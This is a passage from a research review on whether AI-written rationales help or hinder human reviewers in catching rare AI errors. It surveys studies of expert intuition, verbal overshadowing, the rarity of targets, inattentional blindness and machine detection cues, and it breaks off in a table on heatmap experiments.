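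If frames work this way, a misleading rationale could reduce reviewers' sensitivity to failures as well as raise their threshold for objecting, because a reviewer who had accepted the AI's explanation might never recognize the odd feature as odd.

Experts can also be too attached to their own frame. One nurse thought a newborn looked as if she had low blood sugar, but a quick test put the level between 45 and 90, above the critical limit of 45. The nurse repeated the test several times and wondered whether the strips were faulty or she had washed them in water of the wrong temperature. A laboratory test then gave a reading of 25, which proved her right. If the laboratory result had matched the strips, the same behaviour would have looked like a refusal to accept the evidence, which researchers call fixation. Klein and colleagues note that experts may be especially prone to fixation because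 they are good at explaining away inconvenient facts, and that newcomers have often spotted what the original team missed. They also suspect that each fact a person explains away makes the next one easier to dismiss.

### What interviews leave out

Both groups of researchers acknowledged the limits of their evidence. The fireground report presents its data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model, and its researchers did not formally check whether two people would code an incident the same way. They studied how commanders made decisions, not whether those decisions were correct. The 2004 paper does not give counts of how often each kind of detection occurred.

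The biggest omission is false alarms. The officers didn't tell only success stories, since five of the fireground incidents had disappointing outcomes. But a captain who pulls his crew out of a house where the floor then holds has little reason to remember it ten years later. The same goes for a nurse who worries about a baby who turns out to be fine. Without those cases, nobody can tell good judgement from a habit of worrying. Testing whether nurses' worry predicts deterioration requires studies in which nurses record whether they are worried about each patient before the outcome is known.

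Interviews also ask people to put tacit expertise into words. Klein and colleagues cite a 1977 critique by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often don't know what influenced their responses. Other psychologists replied that people can accurately report what they were attending to, and the fireground interviewers tried to limit the interviews to that. This makes the accounts more useful, but it can't remove the effect of knowing the outcome.

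Experts may also be able to describe only part of their skill. At the plastics factory, firefighters reported that the roof felt spongy. Every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced crews, so the commander went up to check, then ordered everyone off. A novice who has read that dangerous roofs feel spongy still can't tell one from a sound roof. In a post on the forum LessWrong summarizing this research, Stuart Armstrong adds that recognition-primed decisions work less well when someone has to justify the choice, as a reviewer does when they must answer a written rationale.

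### Gut feelings with the false alarms counted

Family doctors see many children with coughs and fevers, very few of whom are seriously ill. In 2012, Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues published a study of children with acute illnesses in Belgium. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The researchers then found out which children went to hospital with a serious infection such as meningitis, sepsis or pneumonia.

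Of the children whose illness the doctor had judged not to be severe, six (0.2%) were later admitted with a serious infection. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six and raised 44 false alarms. A gut feeling was more than 25 times as likely in a child with a serious infection as in a child without one. A value of 1 for this measure, called the likelihood ratio, would mean that the feeling was equally likely in both groups.

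Despite the high ratio of 25, only one alarm in 23 was real, and the doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six children. The numbers are also so small that, with two catches out of six, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Mark Shen, who reviewed the study for *The Hospitalist*, also raised the small numbers, noting that only 21 children in the whole study went into hospital.

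Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection. For nearly all of them, they recorded whether the doctor or nurse had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Clinicians had that feeling about 20% of the children, and 1.8% of those children went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest.

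| | Van den Bruel's study, Belgium | Turnbull and colleagues, England |
|---|---|---|
| Children included here | Those judged not severely ill | All with a recorded answer |
| Outcome | Admission with a serious infection | Admission with a respiratory infection |
| Children with that outcome | 6 | 78 |
| Gut feeling present in | 2 (33%) | 30 (38%) |
| False alarms | 44 | 1,676 |
| Likelihood ratio | About 25 | About 1.9 |
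| Real cases per alarm | 1 in 23 | 1 in 57 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | About 1.8 | About 0.5 |

The share of ill children who set off a gut feeling was similar in the two studies, but the rate of false alarms was very different. This is partly because the English clinicians seem to have used the term more broadly. Their strongest predictor of a gut feeling was crackling sounds in the chest, an ordinary clinical sign. But the broader definition doesn't explain the whole difference. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at the 3% of children who gave the clinician a gut feeling despite a low severity score, which is close to the Belgian definition. The study didn't detect a higher chance of hospital admission among these children, and the results were hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the Belgian one.

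The outcomes differed too, since most of the English admissions were for illnesses such as bronchiolitis, wheezing and croup, and only 1% were for pneumonia. A feeling that predicts meningitis well could still be a poor predictor of which child with a cough will need a night in hospital. Treatment may also have made some correct intuitions look wrong, because 82% of the children who worried the clinician got antibiotics, compared with 26% of the others. Turnbull and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since other studies had found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

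Gut feeling no longer predicted admission once the researchers accounted for clinical signs such as wheezing and laboured breathing. They concluded that it probably reflected signs that doctors could check directly, which would challenge the idea that intuition adds information beyond those signs. However, the clinicians reported their gut feeling at the end of a form on which they had just recorded every symptom and sign, so it may have been little more than a summary of the form. A version of the study that asked for the gut feeling first would help to settle this and also test whether writing down the evidence changes the feeling.

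Other studies had results in between. Turnbull and colleagues mention a Danish study in which family doctors' suspicions did predict serious disease. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* (2019) found that a gut feeling that a child was seriously ill had limited value, especially when it came from trainees. Feeling reassured was more useful, because it predicted that the child did not have a serious bacterial infection. The English clinicians with more years in practice reported gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues warn that this didn't make them more accurate. Like Kahneman and Klein, they think accuracy depends on the quality of the feedback.

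Even a modest signal can be useful if doctors combine it with others. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that treats a child as possibly seriously ill if any of four things is present: a gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea in a child aged 1 to 2.5 years. The rule catches 97% of serious infections and correctly rules out serious infection in 87% of other children, though these figures are for the whole rule, not gut feeling alone. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that a doctor who has a gut feeling should examine the child very carefully, ask a more experienced colleague, or tell the parents exactly when to come back. All of these are much less burdensome than sending 23 children to hospital to find one who needs it.

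*A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* (2020), which looked at why seriously ill children reach hospital late, notes that some family doctors had a gut feeling but didn't act on it. They had no AI to contradict, so AI can't be the only reason doctors are reluctant to act on a doubt they can't explain.

These studies are stronger than the interviews because the doctors committed to a judgment before anyone knew the outcome, and because the data include the children who caused no concern. But none of the studies gave the doctors a rationale, so they measure only the intuition a rationale might displace. Klein's two teams made predictions about computer aids. In the 1988 report, his team expected aids that propose options to go unused or make decisions worse under time pressure, and aids that help people understand the situation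 to improve decisions. In the 2004 paper, his team predicted that people given a computer's appraisal would be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who had to build their own picture. An AI rationale gives the reviewer an appraisal and also points to evidence about the situation, so by these predictions it could either help or harm.

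## Laboratory studies of what giving reasons does to judgement

Laboratory experiments can show how putting a judgement into words changes it because, unlike in field studies, researchers randomly choose who has to explain themselves. These experiments show that giving reasons improves some judgements and worsens others, mainly those that rest on things people perceive or feel but can't easily describe. In nearly all of them, however, people produced the words themselves, whereas a reviewer reads an AI system's words, which limits how far each result applies to AI rationales.

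### Describing a face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some viewers then described the robber's face in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. When everyone later tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. This was surprising because going over a memory usually strengthens it.

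Later experiments tended to find smaller effects. A 2012 analysis also found more statistically significant results in the literature than such small studies should produce, which suggests that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories for *Registered replication report* (2014). The laboratories registered their plans in advance and used the original video and photographs.

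The shared instructions mistakenly put the tasks in a different order from the main 1990 experiment. Participants described the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. One laboratory noticed the error, and 22 of the laboratories then repeated the experiment with the crossword first and the description just before the photographs. The 1990 paper had tried both orders, so each replication can be compared with an original experiment.

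| Order of tasks after the video | Effect of describing, 1990 | Effect of describing, replication | 95% interval | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, photographs | −22 points | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 | 31 |
| Crossword, description, photographs | −25 points | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 | 22 |

When the description came just before the photographs, all 22 laboratories found that it impaired recognition. In the other order, the effect was so small that no laboratory could have ruled out zero from its own data. Schooler (2014) called the combined results unequivocal support for verbal overshadowing. They are, but they also show that the effect depends heavily on timing.

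Moving the crossword changed both the delay between seeing the robber and describing him and the delay between describing him and choosing a photograph, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell which delay mattered. If it was the delay before choosing, reviewers may be vulnerable, because they often decide right after reading a rationale. If it was the delay before describing, they are probably safer, because they usually read the rationale with the case still in front of them. The main reason to be careful with the comparison is that a radiologist can look at the scan again, whereas a witness has only a memory of the robber's face.

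It is also unclear whether describing the robber made people worse at recognising him, perhaps by distorting the memory so that no face seemed to match, or just made them more cautious about choosing anyone. Among participants who failed to pick him out, those who had described him were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to choose an innocent man. The difference was about 12 percentage points in one order and 15 in the other. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because the robber was in every line-up, so they could not measure how often people chose someone when he was absent.

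The original memory seems to survive the description. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino discuss the idea that visual and verbal memories coexist and compete. In one of the 1990 experiments, describing did less harm when people had little time to choose, perhaps because the visual memory comes to mind first. The demands of the final test also matter, and according to *When do words hurt?* they can even reverse the effect. If words mask a perception without erasing it, a reviewer who has read a rationale may still have a useful first impression, which a quick response might bring out.

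### When perception outruns vocabulary

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, proposed that describing something impairs recognition of it when a person's perceptual skill exceeds their vocabulary. Faces fit this idea because most people recognise them very well but describe them badly. In earlier research, describing a face had impaired recognition of faces of the viewer's own race but not of other races, which people tend to recognise less well to begin with.

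Wine offered a better test, because some people are skilled at both tasting it and describing it. Melcher and Schooler recruited 107 adults. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training. The 25 experts mostly worked in the wine trade. Each person tasted a red wine, then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. Afterwards they tasted four wines, including the original, and rated how sure they were that each was the one they had tried.

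Describing the wine impaired recognition only among intermediates. Intermediates who did the crossword recognised the wine about as well as experts did, but intermediates averaged 1.9 out of 4 on a wine quiz, against 3.8 for experts. Describing made almost no difference to the experts. Novices did somewhat better after describing, though that could be chance. Among people who did the crossword, those who drank red wine more often recognised the wine better. Among people who described the wine, quiz scores predicted recognition but drinking frequency did not. Describing seems to have made people rely more on what they could say about the wine and less on how it tasted.

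This is fairly reassuring for highly trained experts. Radiologists learn a large vocabulary for what they see and write reports every day, so they resemble the wine professionals. The theory predicts more trouble for people who have learned a lot from practice but have few words for it, like the neonatal nurses who at first couldn't say how they recognised an infection. Even a radiologist may have precise words for the outline of a nodule but none for the feeling that a scan looks wrong, and the theory predicts harm to the second judgement.

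The experiment had about a dozen experts in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on them. Even the intermediates' disadvantage disappeared when they repeated the task with a second set of wines. Schooler and other colleagues had already seen the same fading in studies of faces and music. Reviewers handle thousands of cases, so an effect that disappears this quickly might not matter to them. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people who struggled on the first round may have changed their approach, but a reviewer who seldom learns of missed errors has less reason to do that.

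### Reasons for liking things

A rationale contains reasons as well as descriptions. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams that food experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was only 0.11 for students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam.

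In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argued that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. They argued that evaluating every attribute can instead make the options seem more alike.

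Disagreeing with an expert about jam is not a mistake in the way that missing a tumour is. The students were also amateurs, and Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found in 1989 that explaining an attitude changed it mainly among people who knew little about the subject. The danger to specialists may therefore be smaller than these studies suggest.

The proposed mechanism is that people think of reasons that are easy to state, then adjust their opinions to match. This could still apply to reviewers who read AI rationales, because a rationale is also limited to what can be put into words. A reviewer who judged a case only by the features in the rationale would likewise be basing an opinion on what can be stated, except that the AI would have chosen the features.

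### Explaining and exceptions

The laboratory result that most resembles missing an anomaly is in *The Hazards of Explanation*, by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013). They asked 240 people to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each description included a clue about climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris". For half the participants, one type was always for cold climates and the other for warm ones. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke this rule. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so people could get a perfect score by memorising which colour went with which name.

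After each answer, participants saw the correct name. Some then explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to that type, while others said whatever they were thinking. When the rule had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never classified all ten vehicles correctly in up to 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate clues better and the colours worse.

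In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted who gave, either perfectly or with two exceptions to each pattern. When the patterns had exceptions, people who explained each person's behaviour made more errors than people who only expected to explain it later. The extra errors were clearest on the exceptions, although the comparison with ordinary cases fell just short of statistical significance. Explainers still got more of the exceptions wrong in the fifth and last round, after they had repeatedly seen the right answers.

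Talking can't be the cause, because the comparison group in the vehicle experiment talked too. Williams and colleagues concluded that asking "why?" makes people look for a broad pattern at the expense of details specific to a single case. An AI rationale may do some of this pattern-finding for the reviewer by presenting the case as an example of something familiar.

But the participants were learning new categories, while an expert reviewer already knows what normal cases look like. The exceptions were also arbitrary and made up a fifth of the items. Nothing about a vehicle that broke the rule looked wrong, so people had to remember it rather than notice it. The experiments are good evidence that explaining can make exceptions harder to learn, but much weaker evidence that reading an explanation makes a trained person less likely to notice one.

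Explaining can also help people deal with exceptions, if there is a better rule to find. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies* (2012), Williams, Walker and Lombrozo gave 275 people five examples of how a university ranked students from different courses. The correct rule compared each student's score with the class average and with how spread out the scores were. Simpler rules, such as ranking by raw score, fitted only some of the examples. When four of the five examples contradicted the simpler rules, people who explained the examples improved more than people who wrote down their thoughts. When only one example contradicted them, explaining had no detectable benefit, and the explainers did slightly worse.

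In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo used imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. A creature's habitat predicted its food in six of eight cases, and the direction of its snout predicted it in all eight. People who explained what each creature ate were more likely to discover the snout rule. This seemed to be true even when both exceptions to the habitat rule were newborns, so that people could already predict every case without the snout rule. However, the evidence for this was not strong, since the effect was not significant for the newborn version alone in the first of the two experiments.

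Together, these studies suggest that explaining helps when several odd cases share a cause that people can find. A reviewer typically meets AI errors one at a time, with long gaps between them, so each is easy to explain away. A reviewer who collected a year's errors and tried to explain them as a group would be closer to the conditions under which explaining helped.

### Tasks on which reasons help

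Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (average correlation −0.03), and this held after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better on average than those who worked in silence. All forms of speaking tended to slow people down.

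This seems to conflict with verbal overshadowing, but the tasks were different. Many of the studies used puzzles and reasoning problems, which people can solve in steps they can put into words. An average across such tasks doesn't rule out harm to face recognition. The meta-analysis suggests that organisations can safely ask reviewers to think aloud as they work. It is much less reassuring about having them read a rationale, because the thoughts in it are someone else's.

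Sílvia Mamede and colleagues have found that doctors diagnose some cases better when they give reasons for and against each possible diagnosis. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis and lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that should be there but aren't, then does the same for alternative diagnoses. In a 2008 study of 42 residents (doctors in specialist training), this procedure improved the diagnosis of complex and unusual cases but not of routine ones.

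In a 2010 study, Mamede's team had 36 residents review several cases with known diagnoses, then quickly diagnose new ones. Some of the new cases looked like the earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents did worse on these lookalikes than on the other new cases, which suggests that the earlier diagnoses had misled them. When the residents went back and reflected on the lookalikes, their accuracy improved.

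These results seriously challenge any general claim that analysis displaces good intuition, because reflection helped most on the kinds of cases that raise this worry. But the cases were written descriptions, so the residents had no image or patient to examine, and someone had already put the important findings into words. In the 2010 study, reflection also gave the residents a second attempt and more time, which may account for some of the improvement. The method also differs from a typical AI rationale because it makes doctors look for evidence against their answer, while a rationale that only supports the AI's conclusion leaves reviewers to look for such evidence themselves.

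Kenneth Hammond and colleagues (1987) compared intuition and analysis in the same experts. Twenty-one highway engineers judged the scenic beauty, safety and traffic capacity of rural roads in Colorado. They worked from films of the roads, which encouraged intuition, from bar graphs, which encouraged a mixture of intuition and analysis, and by writing formulas, which required analysis. Hammond's team treated beauty as a task for intuition, capacity as a task for analysis, and safety as something in between. The researchers checked the engineers' answers against outside standards, such as accident records for safety.

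The engineers tended to do best when their way of thinking suited the task. Intuition was often at least as accurate as analysis, and analysis sometimes produced very large errors. One wrong term in a formula can ruin the answer, and an engineer who trusts the formula may not notice. The study is especially relevant because it tested experts on problems from their own field. But they built the formulas from their own knowledge, and the study measured accuracy on ordinary roads, not the detection of rare failures.

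McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested how giving reasons affects intuitive and analytical judgements. The intuitive task was to judge how much other people would like various advertisements, and the analytical task was to estimate quantities such as the length of the Amazon. Writing down reasons made people less accurate about the advertisements and more accurate about the quantities.

Reviewing an AI's conclusion often involves both sorts of task. Checking whether a drug dose follows from a patient's weight is arithmetic, while judging whether an X-ray looks wrong is more like the question about advertisements. If the principle also applies to reading reasons, a rationale could help with the first task and hurt with the second, and an experiment that averaged the two could find no effect.

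### Reading someone else's reasons

To describe a face, a witness has to search a visual memory for things that can be put into words. Reading a rationale requires no such search, so it is likely to cause less verbal overshadowing than writing one. But reading may do more to misdirect the reader. People who write their own reasons start from what they noticed themselves, whereas a rationale they are given can introduce false information, leave out the important feature or seem to come from an authority.

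Melcher and Schooler describe older experiments in which people received a name for each smell when they first encountered it. Correct names improved later recognition, and incorrect ones impaired it. If AI rationales work similarly, they will help reviewers in the many cases the AI gets right and hurt them in the few it gets wrong. However, a one-word name is much simpler than an argument, and these experiments tested memory rather than judgement.

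Even an accurate description written by someone else can harm judgement, as it did when experienced doctors read a list of features before seeing a photograph of a skin disease. This experiment is better evidence about expert reviewers than any study of robbers or jam, because the doctors read the words, could see the image and worked in their own field. However, the list did not argue for a diagnosis.

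Researchers could test this directly by showing reviewers the same image in four conditions. One group would write its own description, a second would read a description by another person, a third would read that same description labelled as written by an AI, and a fourth would do an unrelated task. Comparing the first two groups would show whether writing the description matters, although the researchers would need to match the content of the descriptions. Comparing the second and third would show how much depends on who the reader thinks wrote the description.

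A different risk of relying on someone else's account is that it may be incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this risk using fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for why a car might not start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

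Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by as much as people with the full tree had given to the missing branches. It grew by much less.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | None | 7.8% | – |
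| Volunteers | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Volunteers | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, but those who saw the shortened tree gave the missing causes only about half the weight they should have. When the researchers told volunteers to think about how complete the tree was, the estimates improved but were still too low.

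People may not have forgotten all the missing causes. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that the branches were ambiguous, so people could move a missing cause to a remaining branch. Someone might reasonably count a faulty starter motor as an electrical problem and put it under the battery branch. If so, the table overstates how much people overlooked.

Participants in this study received a structure that someone else had made, as reviewers do with an AI rationale, and some of those who relied on it were experts. In this respect, the study is closer to the use of AI rationales than the studies in which people wrote their own reasons. A rationale that discusses two diseases as possible explanations for a shadow on a scan could make a third seem less likely than it is. The same could happen when an AI gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses or omits a step from its reasoning.

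The experiment also differs from AI-assisted review in that the tree recommended no conclusion, and the mechanics estimated how often cars fail for each reason without a particular car to inspect. With a real car, a mechanic could turn the key and hear that the starter motor was dead, even if the diagram omitted that fault. A reviewer who can examine the original scan or document has a similar chance to discover what the AI omitted, but has to look beyond the features the rationale mentions.

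## Detection experiments with rare targets and machine cues

In detection experiments, people review cases with known answers, and researchers count both misses and false alarms. These experiments show that radiologists can weakly sense that an image is abnormal before they can find the abnormality. They also show that, even without AI, people miss many targets because the targets are rare. Marks, heatmaps and other machine cues sometimes help performance and sometimes hurt it. Most of these cues contain no prose, so these experiments test the effect of directing people's attention without giving them reasons for a conclusion.

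### What a glimpse reveals

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad as soon as it appears. In 2013, the psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues tested this by showing 55 radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Half the images showed subtle cancers. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image seemed, and some also clicked where they thought the problem was.

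The radiologists' sensitivity, or d′, was about 1, which at a neutral threshold means flagging 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal ones. They beat chance even when they saw an image for only a quarter of a second, too short to look at each breast in turn, whereas people with no medical training did not. Yet only 15% of the radiologists' clicks landed on the abnormal area, about what random clicking would achieve, and radiologists who felt surer of an abnormality were no better at finding it. Specialists who examine cells for signs of cancer showed the same pattern with cervical smears.

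In a follow-up, *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) looked for the source of this impression. Across four experiments, 49 breast radiologists saw each image for half a second.

| Image shown | d′ for telling it from a normal image |
|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a lesion | 1.14 |
| One breast, with the lesion | 1.16 |
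| The opposite breast, with no lesion | 0.59 |
| Small patch containing the lesion | 1.47 |
| Small patch of the same breast, without the lesion | 0.33 |
| Small patch of the opposite breast | 0.40 |

Radiologists could tell better than chance that a breast belonged to a woman with cancer, even when the cancer was in her other breast. The signal seems to be spread thinly through the tissue. Sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of independent samples, so combining eight patches with a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 each would give a d′ of about 1, close to the result for a whole breast. The signal is also in the fine texture, since removing fine detail cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing coarse detail made little difference.

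The radiologists were probably not responding to breast density, a risk factor for cancer, because their ratings had almost no correlation with it. But a judgement based on density alone would have done about as well on the opposite breast, and Evans and colleagues could not completely exclude that explanation. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists detected the signal in earlier mammograms that had no visible cancer, from women who later developed the disease.

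These experiments measure tacit expertise more directly than interviews can. Only trained people show the skill, and their judgments predict the correct answer even though they can't point to what they saw.

Evans and colleagues call the signal from a half-second glimpse "nowhere near definitive". Radiologists normally reach a d′ of 2.5 to 3 when they read mammograms. About 0.3% of women screened have breast cancer, or 30 in 10,000. A radiologist judging those 10,000 women from half-second glimpses, with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, would flag about 21 of the 30 cancers and about 3,100 healthy women. About one flag in 150 would be right.

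Newer work also shows that a single radiologist's first impression is unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, each time after a half-second view. Only 13 matched their own earlier ratings closely enough to score 0.6 out of 1, the minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31.

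A closer look doesn't seem to destroy the first impression, which matters for the worry about rationales. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) compared half-second views with unlimited viewing and found that extra time neither hid the signal nor made it much stronger. Radiologists may not make full use of that signal, however. According to *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021), first impressions contain evidence of cancer beyond what people or machines extract from a detailed inspection.

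The radiologists in these experiments were not given written rationales. In a direct test, radiologists would rate their suspicion after glimpsing an image, and again after seeing an AI verdict with or without a rationale. If their suspicion of real cancers fell further after a wrong verdict with a misleading rationale than after the same verdict alone, that would be good evidence that rationales displace recognition.

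### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with ordinary volunteers in a visual search task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

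Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and nobody reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

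| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | About 1.4 | About 1.8 |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images therefore contained enough information for a trained person to find the cancers.

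Radiologists missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the laboratory, as they would with a higher threshold. But a higher threshold may not explain all the additional misses. If sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 1.8, radiologists with a false-alarm rate of 20% would have missed about 17% of cancers, not 30%. With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could be due to chance. The clinic also differed from the laboratory in ways other than prevalence, although Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

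There is stronger laboratory evidence that much of the effect is a shift in the threshold for reporting a target. David Gur and colleagues varied how common disease was in the cases radiologists read and found no change in their overall ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones, but a later analysis showed that their confidence ratings had shifted. Such a shift is partly sensible, because the ideal threshold rises as targets become rarer.

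People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Kunar describes experiments in which people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. A lower threshold for objecting would not correct this failure of attention. An older explanation was that people pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit, but the effect persisted when they could take back a hasty answer. A conference abstract by Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, still attributes the effect to a cautious threshold combined with a shorter search.

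Particular kinds of target can be much rarer than targets in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer may likewise be fairly good at catching an AI system's usual mistakes but miss a kind that appears once a year.

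A reliable AI system's errors are rare targets, so reviewers are likely to miss many of them even if they never see a rationale. Telling reviewers to be careful may not help much. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that about half the cancers missed in screening might be missed because they are rare, and says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect.

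### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can miss something large and obvious when they are looking for something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans (stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images) for small lumps in the lungs. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it, so they missed it because of inattention rather than poor eyesight or an incomplete search.

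The radiologists still did better than the untrained comparison group, none of whom saw the gorilla. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) cites other evidence that expertise usually reduces inattentional blindness, but reports that expertise can also increase it.

A gorilla has no medical meaning, and a radiologist looking for small lumps has good reason to ignore things that look nothing like them. Each radiologist was also shown the gorilla only once, so the experiment can't show how often such misses happen in practice. Some later studies used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, found only five papers on the subject in radiology.

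The gorilla experiment applies most to reviewers whose task has become narrow. A radiologist deciding what is wrong with a patient should be open to anything unusual, but one checking whether a nodule has the outline and position described in a rationale is doing something closer to the experiment's task of counting lumps. The same review notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others. A rationale that begins with a real but minor finding might have this effect.

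To test whether AI rationales weaken reviewers' ability to notice rare failures, researchers could hide something in a case and leave it out of the rationale. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) used a similar method in *Don't blink*, asking physicians to interpret four radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*.

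### Marks that direct the search

Computer-aided detection software, or CAD, marks places on an image where a target may be. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched with and without such marks. The journalist Erik Ridley, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, reported that people with CAD spent much more time looking at the marked areas and searched less of the rest. They found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones, which roughly cancelled the benefit.

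A mark draws attention to a place and also implies that a target is there. People may miss an unmarked target because the marks drew their eyes elsewhere, or because they took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there. Kunar's experiments help to separate these explanations. Students with brief training judged 1,000 mammogram images in each condition, a tenth of which contained a cancer. Of the images with a cancer, the software marked the correct place in 60%, marked the wrong place in 20% and made no mark in the other 20%.

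The students missed cancers most often when there was no mark at all. They seem to have treated a missing mark as a reason to say no, and its main effect was to raise their threshold for reporting a cancer, which was highest in these cases. Marks in the wrong place caused the largest drop in the students' ability to tell whether an image contained a cancer (d′), partly because they led students to report cancers in healthy images.

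In Kunar's second experiment, students who gave a first answer before seeing the CAD marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, especially when the marks were wrong, and raised no more false alarms. But delaying the marks can make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected CAD marks to appear later examined less of the image beforehand than people who expected none.

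Machine marks sometimes lengthen a search instead of cutting it short. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* describes a 2015 British study of colon scans in which marks drew radiologists' eyes to polyps sooner but led them to spend longer on each scan. In mammography, older software produced so many false marks that radiologists tended to dismiss the correct ones too. A more accurate system gives reviewers better reasons to trust its marks and to assume that unmarked areas are clear. That should reduce needless objections but could make the system's rare omissions harder to catch.

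### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested the effect of adding a heatmap to an AI's score in two randomised experiments. All participants saw the same AI score from 0 to 100, and half also saw a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the score. In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

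| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
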